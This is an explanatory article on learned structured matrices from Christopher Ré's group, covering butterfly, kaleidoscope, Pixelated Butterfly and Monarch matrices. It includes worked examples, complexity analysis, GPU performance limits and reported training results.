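# Learned structured matrices from Christopher Ré's group: butterfly factorizations, Monarch and Monarch Mixer

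## Dense layers, fast transforms and the butterfly pattern

Learned structured matrices are a way to train and run neural networks with less computation. Most of a neural network's arithmetic is multiplying lists of numbers by matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), and in an ordinary network, training adjusts every matrix entry freely. A structured matrix can be described with far fewer numbers than it has entries, and its regularity allows faster multiplication. In a learned structured matrix, the designer fixes the pattern beforehand and training sets the values.

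Between 2019 and 2023, Stanford computer scientist Christopher Ré's group developed a series of learned structured matrices. The goal was a sub-quadratic network, one whose computation grows more slowly than the square of its size, so that doubling the size eventually requires less than four times as much computation. A matrix can have a better growth rate and need fewer operations at a given size, yet still run slower than the one it replaces.

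### What a dense layer costs

A dense layer multiplies its input by a matrix in which every entry is a free, learned number. If the input x and the output y both hold n numbers, the matrix W has n rows and n columns, and each output is

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ.

Each output takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, and there are n outputs. With n = 1024, the layer has 1,048,576 parameters and performs 1,048,576 multiplications and 1,047,552 additions for every input. Each arithmetic operation on decimal numbers counts as one FLOP (floating-point operation), so the total is about 2n², or 2.1 million. Doubling n to 2048 quadruples both the parameters and the FLOPs. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2016) point out in *A two-pronged progress in structured dense matrix vector multiplication* that an arbitrary matrix requires a number of operations proportional to n² in the worst case, so any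 saving has to come from restricting the matrix.

Dense layers matter so much because the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, relies on them. A Transformer holds a list of d features for each position in a text, where d is called the model dimension. Its attention layers mix information across positions by comparing each position with the others and averaging their contents. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers mix the features within each position, usually through two dense layers with a simple nonlinear function between them. Attention layers also contain dense layers, called projections, which prepare the features for comparison.

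A block usually has four projections of d² parameters each, and an MLP that widens the features to 4d and narrows them again, which adds 8d². The dense layers therefore need 12d² multiplications per position, while comparing and averaging over a text of N positions needs about 2Nd. With d and N both at 1024, that is 12.6 million multiplications against 2.1 million, so the dense layers account for about six sevenths of the total. Comparing and averaging needs more multiplications than the dense layers only when the text is longer than 6d, here 6,144 positions. *Monarchs and Butterflies* (Fu, 2023), a survey of the programme by one of its members, cites an analysis in which matrix multiplications of all kinds made up as much as 99% of a model's FLOPs. It attributes a major part of those FLOPs, especially in large models, to the MLP and projection layers.

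### A full matrix from sparse factors

Some matrices have no zeros at all and still allow fast multiplication. The best known belongs to the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. For four points, with i the square root of −1, the matrix equals a product of three much emptier ones:

```
[ 1   1   1   1 ]   [ 1  0   1   0 ] [ 1   1   0   0 ] [ 1  0  0  0 ]
[ 1  -i  -1   i ] = [ 0  1   0  -i ] [ 1  -1   0   0 ] [ 0  0  1  0 ]
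[ 1  -1   1  -1 ]   [ 1  0  -1   0 ] [ 0   0   1   1 ] [ 0  1  0  0 ]
[ 1   i  -1  -i ]   [ 0  1   0   i ] [ 0   0   1  -1 ] [ 0  0  0  1 ]
```

The factors act from right to left. The rightmost is a permutation, a fixed reordering that turns (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₀, x₂, x₁, x₃), putting the even-numbered entries before the odd-numbered ones. The middle factor takes a two-point Fourier transform of each half, which is a sum and a difference. The left factor combines the halves, pairing their first entries with each other and their second entries with each other. For the input (1, 2, 3, 4), the reordering gives (1, 3, 2, 4), the two small transforms give (4, −2) and (6, −2), and the combining step gives (10, −2 + 2i, −2, −2 − 2i), the same result as multiplying by the full matrix.

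At this size there is little to gain, since the two arithmetic factors hold eight nonzero entries each and the full matrix holds sixteen. The advantage comes from repeating the split. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) reduces an n-point transform to two transforms of n/2 points plus one combining step, then reduces each of those to two of n/4 points, and so on. In *Learning Fast Algorithms for Linear Transforms Using Butterfly Factorizations*, Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019, revised 2021) write the unrolled recursion as log₂ n sparse factors and a single combined permutation. Each factor has two nonzeros per row, so together the factors have 2n log₂ n. For n = 1024, that makes ten factors with 20,480 nonzeros in total, compared with 1,048,576 in the full matrix. The number of operations is O(n log n), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to n log n.

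Sparse factors can have a dense product because each factor doubles the number of inputs that every value depends on. A value depends on two inputs after the first factor, four after the second, and all 1,024 after the tenth. In a wiring diagram, the lines that combine each pair of values into a new pair cross in the shape that gave the *butterfly* pattern its name. Other transforms have the same pattern, including the Hadamard transform, whose matrix contains only 1 and −1 up to scaling. *Flexible Multi-layer Sparse Approximations of Matrices and Applications* (Le Magoarou and Gribonval, 2015) uses it as its example. At size 32, the Hadamard matrix has 1,024 entries, but it can be written as a product of five factors with 64 nonzeros each, or 320 in total.

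### Sparse products and fast algorithms

Multiplying by sparse factors one after another is fast. The programme starts from the less obvious converse, that every matrix with a fast multiplication algorithm has a sparse factorization. De Sa and colleagues, including Ré, Albert Gu and Atri Rudra, stated this equivalence at the SODA conference in 2018 using a quantity they call sparse product width. The width of a factorization is the total number of nonzeros in its factors minus the sum of the dimensions that neighbouring factors share. The width of a matrix is the smallest width among its factorizations without superfluous rows or columns. Up to a constant factor, it equals the running time of the fastest multiplication algorithm built from arithmetic operations.

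A row with r nonzeros combines r earlier values, which takes r − 1 steps of the form z = ax + by, so a factorization with few nonzeros gives a short program. Conversely, any program made of such steps can be written as a product of matrices, one per step. Each matrix copies all the existing values and adds one row whose only nonzeros are a and b. The copied values add nonzeros without adding work, which is why the definition subtracts the shared dimensions.

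Stanford DAWN's *Butterflies Are All You Need* (2019), a plain-language post about the first butterfly paper, gives the rule "roughly speaking" as S operations for S nonzeros. Without the correction, this rule fails for running totals, which need only n − 1 additions, even though De Sa and colleagues show that no factorization of the corresponding matrix keeps its plain count of nonzeros proportional to n. They don't claim to have discovered the equivalence, which specialists in arithmetic complexity already knew in other forms.

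The theorem guarantees that a factorization exists but does not locate its nonzeros, so anyone training a network still has to find them. Finding the shortest program for a given matrix is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The choice of which entries can be nonzero is also discrete. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes numbers in small steps that reduce the error, and no small step leads from one pattern of nonzeros to another. Even one 1024 by 1024 factor with 2,048 nonzeros allows more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ patterns. According to Dao and colleagues, earlier searches for fast transforms through a discrete space of symbolic forms got no further than 8 by 8 matrices.

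Fixing the positions in a butterfly pattern removes this search. Each entry of the product is then a sum of products of the free values, so it varies smoothly with them and gradient descent applies directly. The butterfly is a plausible pattern because many known fast algorithms use recursive halving, including those for Fourier, cosine and convolution matrices. But the restriction is severe, since 20,480 adjustable values cannot reproduce every matrix with a million independent entries.

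A fixed pattern also doesn't guarantee that the best values are easy to find. *Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization With Fixed Support* (2021) proves that approximating a given matrix by factors with fixed nonzero positions is NP-hard in general. The butterfly pattern is an exception. *Efficient Identification of Butterfly Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval, 2021) proves that a matrix with exact butterfly structure has essentially one such factorization, which can be recovered by repeatedly splitting the matrix into two factors. For matrices that fit the pattern only approximately, *Butterfly factorization with error guarantees* (Le, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm whose error is at most log₂ n − 1 times the smallest possible, or nine times at n = 1024. These guarantees apply to approximating a known matrix.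 A network in training has no target matrix, so evidence that gradient descent finds good values there has to come from experiments.

### Why fewer FLOPs may not save time

Most large networks run on GPUs, chips that perform many operations at once but run some kinds much faster than others. *Monarch Mixer* (Fu, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tensor cores on Nvidia's A100, circuits built only for multiplying blocks of matrices, reach 312 trillion FLOPs per second at half precision. Arithmetic outside them reaches at most 19 trillion. A method that bypasses the tensor cores must therefore cut the FLOPs more than sixteenfold to save any time.

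In the running example, the slower circuits cancel most of the gain. Peca-Medlin and Trogdon (2022), in *Growth factors of random butterfly matrices and the stability of avoiding pivoting*, count 3n log₂ n FLOPs for multiplying by a butterfly matrix, against about 2n² for a general one. At n = 1024 that is 30,720 against 2.1 million, a 68-fold reduction, but the slower circuits reduce the speedup to about fourfold. At n = 256 the reduction is 21-fold, and there is almost no speedup.

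Memory bandwidth also limits the speed of butterfly factors. The A100's main memory delivers about 2 trillion bytes per second, or one trillion half-precision numbers, so the tensor cores need to do about 300 operations per number delivered to stay busy. A dense layer can reach this ratio because a GPU processes many inputs together and reuses each weight it fetches across all of them. A butterfly factor does only three operations for each number it produces, so if the program writes the result back to main memory after each factor, the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data. The factors also have to run in sequence, which limits how much of the work the GPU can do in parallel.

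The placement of the nonzeros also matters, because a GPU reads memory in blocks. In their model, Dao, Chen and colleagues (*Pixelated Butterfly*, 2022) assume that reading one number takes as long as reading its whole block. A 1024 by 1024 matrix contains 1,024 blocks of 32 by 32, so 1,024 nonzeros, about 0.1% of the entries, can make the GPU read the whole matrix if each falls in a different block. In their tests, grouping nonzeros into blocks made operations up to ten times faster than patterns that ignored block boundaries. They also report that even with a specialised GPU program, butterfly multiplication became faster than dense multiplication only at around n = 1024.

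FLOP utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a computation achieves, combines these effects in one number. On another Nvidia chip, the RTX 4090, Fu and colleagues list 95.5% for a dense MLP layer and 3.0% for an FFT, both with inputs of about 64,000 numbers. Despite its low utilization, the FFT is still faster than a dense multiplication at that size because it needs more than a thousand times fewer operations. At layer widths near 1,000, the difference in operation count is far smaller, and which method is faster depends on the details of the hardware.

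### Earlier butterflies and the five papers

Butterfly matrices predate the work of Ré's group. D. Stott Parker introduced random butterfly matrices, with no learned entries, in 1995, partly with a co-author named Lê, to speed up the solution of linear equations. Standard elimination repeatedly exchanges rows to avoid dividing by zero or by very small numbers, which moves a lot of data. *Generalizing Random Butterfly Transforms to Arbitrary Matrix Sizes* (Lindquist, Luszczek and Dongarra, 2024) describes Parker's alternative, which scrambles the system with random butterflies first and then eliminates without exchanges.

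In numerical analysis, Li, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Butterfly Factorization*, a team that included Lexing Ying at Stanford, compressed matrices from wave and transform problems into about log n sparse factors. Their method works when particular submatrices are close to low rank, that is, when a few rows and columns nearly determine them. Le Magoarou and Gribonval came closer to machine learning by fitting sparse factors to matrices and data, and their method could choose the positions of the nonzeros as well as the values. The Stanford programme combined the fixed pattern with values trained inside a neural network. Its five main papers are these:

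- **2019, butterfly matrices.** Tri Dao was first author of the paper by Dao and colleagues, which made the entries of the butterfly factors learnable.
- **2020, kaleidoscope matrices.** Dao again came first, with Nimit Sohoni and Albert Gu as equal contributors, on Dao, Sohoni and colleagues (2020, revised 2021), *Kaleidoscope*, which multiplies butterflies together to represent a wider range of matrices.
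- **2022, Pixelated Butterfly.** Dao and Beidi Chen led the work equally and settled the order of their names by a coin flip. The method replaces the butterfly product with one sparse matrix arranged in blocks, plus a low-rank term.
- **2022, Monarch matrices.** Dao led Dao, Chen and colleagues (2022), *Monarch*, which uses two block-diagonal matrices, zero outside blocks along the diagonal, with fixed permutations.
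- **2023, Monarch Mixer.** Dan Fu led the last of the five, which extends Monarch matrices from dense layers to attention.

Ré is the last author of all five papers, as the head of the laboratory usually is in computer science. Rudra, a theorist at the University at Buffalo, is the only other person who worked on all five.

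## Butterfly, kaleidoscope and pixelated butterfly matrices

### Learning the entries of a butterfly

A butterfly factor of size k consists of four diagonal matrices in a two-by-two arrangement:

```
B_k = [ D₁  D₂ ]
      [ D₃  D₄ ]
```

Each diagonal matrix has k/2 diagonal entries. If u is the first half of the input and v the second, the two halves of the output are D₁u + D₂v and D₃u + D₄v. The factor therefore mixes values in k/2 separate pairs, with the members of each pair k/2 places apart. For a vector of length n, where n is a power of two, n/k such factors form the diagonal blocks of an n × n matrix. A butterfly matrix is the product of these n × n matrices for k = n, n/2, …, 2. It mixes neighbouring values first and the two halves of the vector last.

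In 2019 Dao and colleagues made the diagonal entries trainable. All the factors at one level shared the same values, so the matrix had 2n + n + … + 4 = 4n − 4 parameters, or 4,092 at n = 1024. Later work dropped this sharing, making each of the 20,480 nonzeros a separate parameter.

A butterfly matrix cannot perform some reorderings of its input, including the even-odd reordering that begins the FFT. With four points, that reordering puts x₀ in position 0 and x₁ in position 2. But the first butterfly factor mixes x₀ and x₁ into a value z₀, and the outputs in positions 0 and 2 depend on x₀ and x₁ only through z₀, so no choice of entries can send x₀ to one and x₁ to the other.

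The 2019 method therefore learns a permutation as well. Each level has three yes/no choices: whether to separate the even-numbered entries from the odd-numbered ones, whether to reverse the first half, and whether to reverse the second half. That gives eight options per level and about a billion combinations over ten levels. To avoid searching through them, the method replaces each choice with a probability p and outputs p times the reordered vector plus (1 − p) times the original. Gradient descent can adjust p smoothly. After training, the learned transforms typically put weight of at least 0.99 on a single permutation.

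The first experiments fitted the product to the full matrix of a known transform by minimising the squared difference between the two. At sizes up to 1024, one butterfly with its permutation recovered the Fourier, Hadamard, cosine, sine and Hartley transforms (the last is a real-valued relative of the Fourier transform). Convolution needed two butterflies with two permutations, which recovered it at sizes up to 512. Sparse matrices, low-rank matrices and sums of the two failed to recover the transforms with the same number of nonzeros.

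Dao and colleagues describe this as recovery "to machine precision", but their threshold was a root-mean-square error of 10⁻⁴ per entry. Every entry of the scaled 1024-point Fourier matrix has magnitude 1/32, so the threshold allows an error of about 0.3% of an entry's magnitude. The transforms that the method recovered all have fast algorithms with the butterfly structure. For the Legendre transform, whose known fast algorithms follow a more general recursion, the method did only slightly better than the alternatives.

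A second set of experiments trained butterflies inside neural networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network with one dense hidden layer classified 46.03% of test images correctly. Replacing that layer with two complex-valued butterflies, with permutations fixed to the FFT's reordering rather than learned, raised accuracy to 49.93% with 39 times fewer parameters. Having fewer parameters does not by itself explain the gain, because a low-rank layer with 57 times fewer parameters than the dense layer reached only 32.28%, compared with 48.69% for a real-valued butterfly version of the same size. One likely reason for the gain is that two butterflies can represent any convolution, an operation that suits images.

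Still, the dense network is a weak baseline. ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, scored 93.58% on the same images. Adding a dense layer before the final layer raised this to 93.89 ± 0.19%, and adding a butterfly layer instead raised it to 94.01 ± 0.09%. The 0.12-point difference is within the error, so the butterfly layer matched the dense one while adding only 0.07% to the network's parameters.

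### Kaleidoscope matrices

In 2020 Dao and colleagues removed the need for a separate permutation. They multiplied one butterfly matrix by the transpose of another, which applies the same kinds of factor in the opposite order, and proved that such a pair can represent every permutation. A kaleidoscope matrix of width w and expansion e is the upper-left n by n corner of a product of w pairs of size en. It has 4wen log₂(en) parameters. At n = 1024, a single pair with no expansion (w = e = 1) has 40,960 parameters. With w = e = 2, the largest values in the experiments, the matrix has 180,224, about a sixth as many as a dense layer of the same size.

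Their main theorem applies to any matrix with a fast multiplication algorithm. If the algorithm uses s gates, each computing a linear combination of earlier values, and has depth d, the length of the longest chain in which each gate depends on the one before, then the matrix is a kaleidoscope matrix of width O(d) and expansion O(s/n), with O(ds log s) parameters.

The proof builds on the result about permutations. A matrix with at most n nonzeros is a product of two butterflies once its rows and columns are in a suitable order, and butterfly pairs can do the reordering. A matrix with more nonzeros is a sum of such matrices, and a sum of kaleidoscope matrices is a kaleidoscope matrix with a larger width. An algorithm of depth d corresponds to a product of sparse matrices, each of which can therefore be written in kaleidoscope form.

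The theorem describes growth rates, and its logarithmic factors matter at practical sizes. The FFT at n = 1024 has about 10,240 gates and depth 10, so even with the hidden constant set to one, ds log₂ s is about 1.36 million, more than the 1.05 million entries of the full matrix. Constructions for particular transforms are much smaller. Zheng and colleagues note that two pairs suffice for the Fourier matrix, for a total of 81,920 parameters, and that one pair suffices for a circular convolution.

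The theorem also shows only that suitable entries exist, and gradient descent may not find them. One experiment tested this by shuffling the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image with the same unknown permutation. A kaleidoscope layer in front of a convolutional network learned to undo most of the shuffling. Accuracy reached 93.6%, compared with 84.4% using a dense layer instead and 94.9% on unshuffled images. But training also used a loss that favoured smooth images, which is a strong hint about how to unshuffle them.

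For a known matrix, later algorithms have guarantees that gradient descent lacks. Zheng and colleagues use the bottleneck described above for four points. Outputs 0 and 2 receive x₀ and x₁ only through z₀, so the corresponding two-by-two part of the matrix has rank one, meaning its columns are multiples of each other. Splitting a butterfly matrix into two factors amounts to finding such rank-one parts, a problem that the singular value decomposition, a standard method for low-rank approximation, solves exactly. The full procedure takes O(n²) operations, comparable to a few multiplications by the dense matrix. It was faster and more accurate than gradient descent on the Fourier and Hadamard matrices.

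Le and colleagues' algorithm keeps the error within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible error. For some cases, they prove a tighter bound of √(log₂ n − 1) times the smallest possible error, which is a factor of three at n = 1024. Their guarantee requires a property they call chainability, which means that multiplying neighbouring factors must give a matrix with the same kind of pattern. Butterflies have this property, but the guarantee does not cover the larger family of kaleidoscope matrices, which lack it.

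Kaleidoscope matrices did well where they replaced a fixed, hand-designed step. ShuffleNet, a small image network, splits its features into groups and uses a fixed permutation to pass information between them. Dao and colleagues replaced this permutation with learned kaleidoscope matrices. On ImageNet, a standard image classification test, the smallest version's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 49.2%, with about a tenth more parameters. The largest version gained only 1.2 points. In speech recognition, a kaleidoscope layer replaced most of the hand-designed audio processing, and the error rate rose only from 14.2% to 14.6%.

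The test closest to the programme's main goal replaced the dense layers in the decoder of a German-to-English translation model. The model shrank from 39 million to 30 million parameters, and its speed rose 36%, from 3.6 to 4.9 sentences per second. Its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, fell from 35.2 to 34.2. The test ran on a single CPU thread and translated one sentence at a time. These conditions favour a structured matrix, because a dense layer then cannot reuse the weights it fetches across many inputs.

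### Memory traffic on GPUs

The speedups were much smaller on GPUs because the factors are applied one after another and their nonzeros are scattered. At n = 1024, Dao and colleagues measured training steps only 15% faster than with a dense matrix, although the butterfly factors have 51 times fewer nonzeros.

Gonon, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Inference with Kronecker-Sparse Matrices*, measured how running time is spent for a broader family of sparse factors. Four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, describe each sparsity pattern. The factor has *a* blocks along its diagonal, and each block is a *b* × *c* grid of *d* × *d* diagonal matrices. A butterfly factor has *b* = *c* = 2. The fastest existing GPU programs reorder the input to put related values side by side, multiply by small dense blocks, and reorder the output.

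For each input vector, the two reorderings move acd + abd numbers, while the matrix product takes abcd multiplications. That is (b + c)/(bc) numbers moved per multiplication, so smaller blocks require more data movement for the same amount of arithmetic. The reorderings took up to half of the running time in single precision (32-bit numbers) and 40% to 80% in half precision.

The smallest blocks in this benchmark were 48 by 48, which gives a ratio of 1/24. The ratio for a butterfly factor is 1, so the original butterflies should perform far worse than anything in the benchmark. Gonon and colleagues could not compile the 2019 butterfly programs with recent Nvidia software, and they left out their own version because it was too slow.

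They also wrote a new GPU program that combines the three steps. It loads the scattered values into the chip's faster memory, multiplies them, and writes the results to their final positions. This cuts memory traffic for inputs and outputs to a third. On an A100 in single precision, the program was faster than every alternative on 85% of about 600 patterns. Its median speedup was 1.4×, and it reduced energy use by a median of 15%.

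The advantage depends heavily on numerical precision and memory layout. In half precision, where tensor cores are available, the new program was fastest on only 38% of the patterns. These percentages come from tests in which each program used its preferred memory layout. With the default layout in PyTorch, the software library used for the tests, the new program was fastest on 20% of the patterns in single precision and on none in half precision.

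In complete networks, again in single precision, products of two sparse factors with the new program cut running time by 22% for a small image Transformer and 16% for the language model GPT-2 Medium, compared with 11% and 12% with the older program. These tests measured only speed, without training the modified networks, so they do not show how the replacement would affect accuracy.

### Pixelated Butterfly

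Dao and colleagues took a different approach to GPU speed in Pixelated Butterfly, first released in 2021. They changed the matrix itself in three steps to suit the hardware.

Pixelated Butterfly replaces each nonzero in the butterfly factors with a small dense block, typically 32 by 32, the smallest size that the hardware handles efficiently. This loses no expressiveness, since the paper proves that butterfly matrices with larger blocks include those with smaller ones, but it uses more parameters. At n = 1024 the matrix has 32 blocks per side, so it needs five factors instead of ten, but those five hold 327,680 entries, compared with 20,480 for the ordinary butterfly.

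**A sum instead of a product.** Suppose each factor is close to the identity matrix I, which leaves its input unchanged. The product can then be written with a small number λ and expanded:

(I + λBₙ)(I + λBₙ/₂) … (I + λB₂) = I + λ(B₂ + B₄ + … + Bₙ) + terms in λ² and higher.

The flat butterfly keeps only the first two terms on the right. They form a single sparse matrix, so the GPU doesn't have to apply a sequence of factors.

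This step loses the property that made butterflies powerful, which is that a product of sparse factors can be dense, because a sum of those factors stays sparse. With blocks of 32 at n = 1024, each row of blocks has six nonzero blocks out of 32, so each output depends on 192 inputs instead of 1,024. The flat pattern therefore cannot represent the Fourier matrix, which has no zeros. The expansion is also accurate only for small λ, where the factors are close to the identity. The FFT's factors are far from the identity because they mix the two members of each pair with equal weight.

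**An added low-rank term.** The final form of each weight matrix is

W = γB + (1 − γ)UVᵀ,

where B is the flat block butterfly, U and V are tall, narrow matrices, and γ is a learned number that balances the two parts. The low-rank term reconnects every output to every input, but only through a few shared sums. With 32 such sums at n = 1024, U and V hold 65,536 entries and B holds 196,608. The total is exactly a quarter of the dense matrix, with a quarter of that total in the low-rank term. This matches the authors' rule of thumb, which gives the low-rank term between a quarter and a third of the budget.

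With the block size and rank fixed, the compute needed for the complete pattern grows in proportion to n log n. In practice, the designer sets a compute limit for each layer and adjusts the rank and the number of butterfly levels to reach it. If that limit is a fixed share of the dense layer's compute, such as 10%, the compute still grows as n².

Dao and colleagues trained image and language models from scratch with this pattern. Mixer is an image network that consists mainly of dense layers, ViT is a Transformer for images, and GPT-2 is a family of language models from OpenAI. WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

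| Model | Measure | Dense | Pixelated Butterfly | Training speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy | 75.6% | 76.3% | 2.3× |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet accuracy | 77.7% | 77.5% | 1.9× |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy | 78.5% | 78.6% | 2.0× |
| GPT-2 Small | WikiText-103 perplexity | 22.2 | 22.5 | 2.1× |
| GPT-2 Medium | WikiText-103 perplexity | 20.9 | 21.0 | 2.5× |

Unlike the 2019 and 2020 results, these are measured savings in the time needed to train whole networks on GPUs, at nearly the same quality. In a comparison on a smaller Mixer, Pixelated Butterfly ran 2.1 times as fast as the dense network and gained a point of accuracy. RigL, a method that searches for a good sparse pattern during training, ran at 0.8 times the dense network's speed and lost 2.5 points.

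The largest speedup was 5.2 times, on Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with inputs of 1,024 to 4,096 positions, where attention takes most of the time. That figure is dated because the dense baseline did not use FlashAttention, a 2022 method by Dao, Fu and others that computes exact attention with less memory traffic.

Further tests measured the parts' separate contributions. At 10% density, Pixelated Butterfly was 2.7 times faster than the dense version, well short of the tenfold speedup that a count of operations would suggest. It was 3 times faster than the ordinary butterfly, which implies that the ordinary butterfly was about 10% slower than dense. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was best with about a quarter of the budget in the low-rank term.

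The method also had to cover most of the network. In a small ViT, the MLP layers take about twice as much computation as attention. Even if attention took no time, the two together would run only 1.5 times faster, so a large speedup requires reducing the computation in the MLP layers too.

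## Monarch matrices as replacements for dense layers

### Two factors of dense blocks

Pixelated Butterfly is fast because it replaces the butterfly's product of factors with a sum. The Monarch matrix, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the product but needs only two factors, and the nonzeros of each factor form dense blocks. If n = m², an n by n Monarch matrix has the form

M = P L Pᵀ R.

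R and L are block-diagonal, each with m learned blocks of size m by m. P is a fixed permutation that arranges a vector row by row in an m by m grid, transposes the grid, and reads the result row by row. Pᵀ reverses this by transposing the grid again, so P and Pᵀ are the same.

To multiply by M, write the input as a grid. R multiplies each row of the grid by its own block. The transpose turns columns into rows, so L multiplies each column by its own block, and the last permutation restores the order. After R, each value depends on the m inputs in one row. After L, it depends on all n. For n = 4, take these blocks:

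```
R₁ = [ 1  2 ]   R₂ = [ 1  0 ]   L₁ = [ 1  3 ]   L₂ = [ 2  1 ]
     [ 1  1 ]        [ 1  0 ]        [ 2  0 ]        [ 2  2 ]
```

The input (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). R₁ turns the top row into (5, 3), and R₂ turns the bottom row into (3, 3). The columns are now (5, 3) and (3, 3). L₁ turns the left column into (14, 10), and L₂ turns the right column into (9, 12). Reading the grid row by row gives the output (14, 9, 10, 12).

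Grouping the factors of a butterfly matrix gives the same form. At n = 1024, a butterfly matrix has ten factors. The first five to act combine values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 places apart, so they mix values only within blocks of 32 neighbours. Their product, R, is therefore block-diagonal, with 32 blocks of 32 by 32. The other five combine values 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 places apart, which lie in the same column of the 32 by 32 grid. A transpose makes these values neighbours, so the product of these five factors becomes the block-diagonal matrix L.

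Every butterfly matrix of this size is therefore a Monarch matrix, but not every Monarch matrix is a butterfly matrix, because five butterfly factors give each block only 320 adjustable values, while a Monarch matrix lets all 1,024 entries of the block vary independently.

This freedom requires more parameters. A Monarch matrix has 2n√n of them, or 65,536 at n = 1024, compared with 20,480 for a butterfly and 1,048,576 for a dense layer. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 2.8 for a Monarch matrix, slightly more than 2 for a butterfly and 4 for a dense layer. In exchange, a GPU can run each Monarch factor as a batch of small matrix multiplications, which standard software libraries handle well and which can run on tensor cores.

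### Finding the nearest Monarch matrix

Two factors also make it possible to convert a trained dense layer with no guesswork. Suppose an input sits at row k and column i of its grid, and an output at row ℓ and column j. The input can reach the output only through the intermediate value at row k and column j, so the matrix entry that connects them is one number from L times one number from R:

M(ℓj, ki) = Lⱼ(ℓ, k) · Rₖ(j, i).

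Fixing j and k and letting ℓ and i vary gives an m by m slice of the matrix. This slice is column k of Lⱼ times row j of Rₖ, so it has rank one. The matrix has n such slices, and each parameter belongs to exactly one of them.

Cutting a dense matrix A into these slices and replacing each with its best rank-one approximation therefore gives the Monarch matrix nearest to A, measured by the sum of squared differences. Each of the n slices needs a singular value decomposition of about m³ operations, so the total is O(n^2.5). The approximation is the true optimum because a Monarch matrix needs only one split, whereas a butterfly matrix needs repeated splitting.

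For a 4 by 4 matrix, each slice pairs rows 1 and 3, or rows 2 and 4, with the left or right two columns:

```
A = [ 1  2  3  0 ]      M = [ 1  2  3  0 ]
    [ 3  1  1  0 ]          [ 2  2  1  0 ]
    [ 2  4  0  1 ]          [ 2  4  0  0 ]
    [ 1  3  2  0 ]          [ 2  2  2  0 ]
```

Rows 1 and 3 on the left form the slice (1, 2), (2, 4), which already has rank one, as does the slice from rows 2 and 4 on the right. Rows 1 and 3 on the right form (3, 0), (0, 1), with singular values 3 and 1. Keeping only the larger one gives (3, 0), (0, 0). Rows 2 and 4 on the left form (3, 1), (1, 3), with singular values 4 and 2, and the best rank-one approximation has 2 in every position. The total squared error is 1² + 2² = 5, while the squared entries of A sum to 60. The factors of M are the four blocks in the multiplication example above.

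### Training, pretraining and fine-tuning

Dao and colleagues tested Monarch layers in three ways. In the most direct, they replaced the dense layers in attention and the MLPs, started from random values and trained as usual:

| Model | Measure | Dense | Monarch | Share of parameters | Training speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-S/16 | ImageNet accuracy | 74.0% | 73.7% | 38% | 1.7× |
| Mixer-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy | 77.7% | 77.8% | 35% | 1.9× |
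| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet accuracy | 79.4% | 79.1% | 40% | 1.9× |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet accuracy | 78.5% | 78.9% | 38% | 2.0× |
| GPT-2 Small | WikiText-103 perplexity | 20.6 | 20.7 | 58% | 1.8× |
| GPT-2 Medium | WikiText-103 perplexity | 20.9 | 20.3 | 46% | 2.0× |

These speedups are based on training times measured on Nvidia's V100, an older GPU. They are smaller than the reduction in arithmetic. ViT-B/16 needed 3.0 times fewer FLOPs but trained only 2.0 times as fast. The matrices were also not the only change in the comparison, because Dao and colleagues turned off dropout or a similar technique for preventing overfitting in the Monarch models, which were smaller. Overfitting was a real risk because training made 300 passes over the images and 100 over WikiText-103.

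Monarch matrices were also tested as replacements for fixed Fourier transforms. In a network that predicts fluid flow, learned Monarch matrices cut the error from 0.017 to 0.010 in the least chaotic case and from 0.155 to 0.136 in the most chaotic. For reconstructing MRI scans from incomplete data, a Monarch matrix that started as the inverse Fourier transform improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 0.7 to 1.5 decibels over the fixed transform.

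The second method uses Monarch matrices for only part of training. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Monarch layers for 90% of the steps, multiplied the factors together into dense matrices, and trained those for the remaining 10%. On OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, the model reached the same perplexity as a fully dense run, 18.0, in half the time. For BERT-large, a Google language model that produces representations of text, they switched after 70% of the training. Training was 3.5 times faster than with a widely used implementation but only 23% faster than with Nvidia's highly optimized one. The finished model is dense, so it takes as much compute to run as one that was dense throughout training.

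The third method uses the projection to convert a pretrained model before fine-tuning. On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, the Monarch version of BERT-large scored 79.6 on average, compared with 80.4 for the dense model. The Monarch version had 144 million parameters instead of 335 million, and fine-tuning was 1.7 times as fast. For the smaller BERT-base, the score fell from 78.6 to 78.3, and fine-tuning was 1.5 times as fast.

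### A constant-factor saving

The n√n growth rate requires √n blocks per factor, or 32 at n = 1024. Dao and colleagues typically used two to four, and the ViT and GPT-2 models in the table used four, so none of these language and image experiments tests that rate.

With b blocks per factor, each block is n/b by n/b, so each factor has n²/b entries and the two together have 2n²/b. For a square layer, two blocks per factor therefore save no parameters, and four blocks halve the dense layer's count. At n = 1024, four blocks give 524,288 parameters, eight times as many as 32 blocks. If b stays at four as n grows, parameters and FLOPs still grow quadratically, as in a dense layer, and the saving remains a factor of two.

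The saving is larger for the MLP layers, which aren't square. A layer that widens d features to 4d has 4d² dense parameters and 5d²/b Monarch parameters, or 31% of the dense count at b = 4. For the whole Transformer block, the count falls from 12d² to 4.5d² at the same b. This is 37.5% of the dense count, close to the 38% measured for ViT-B/16.

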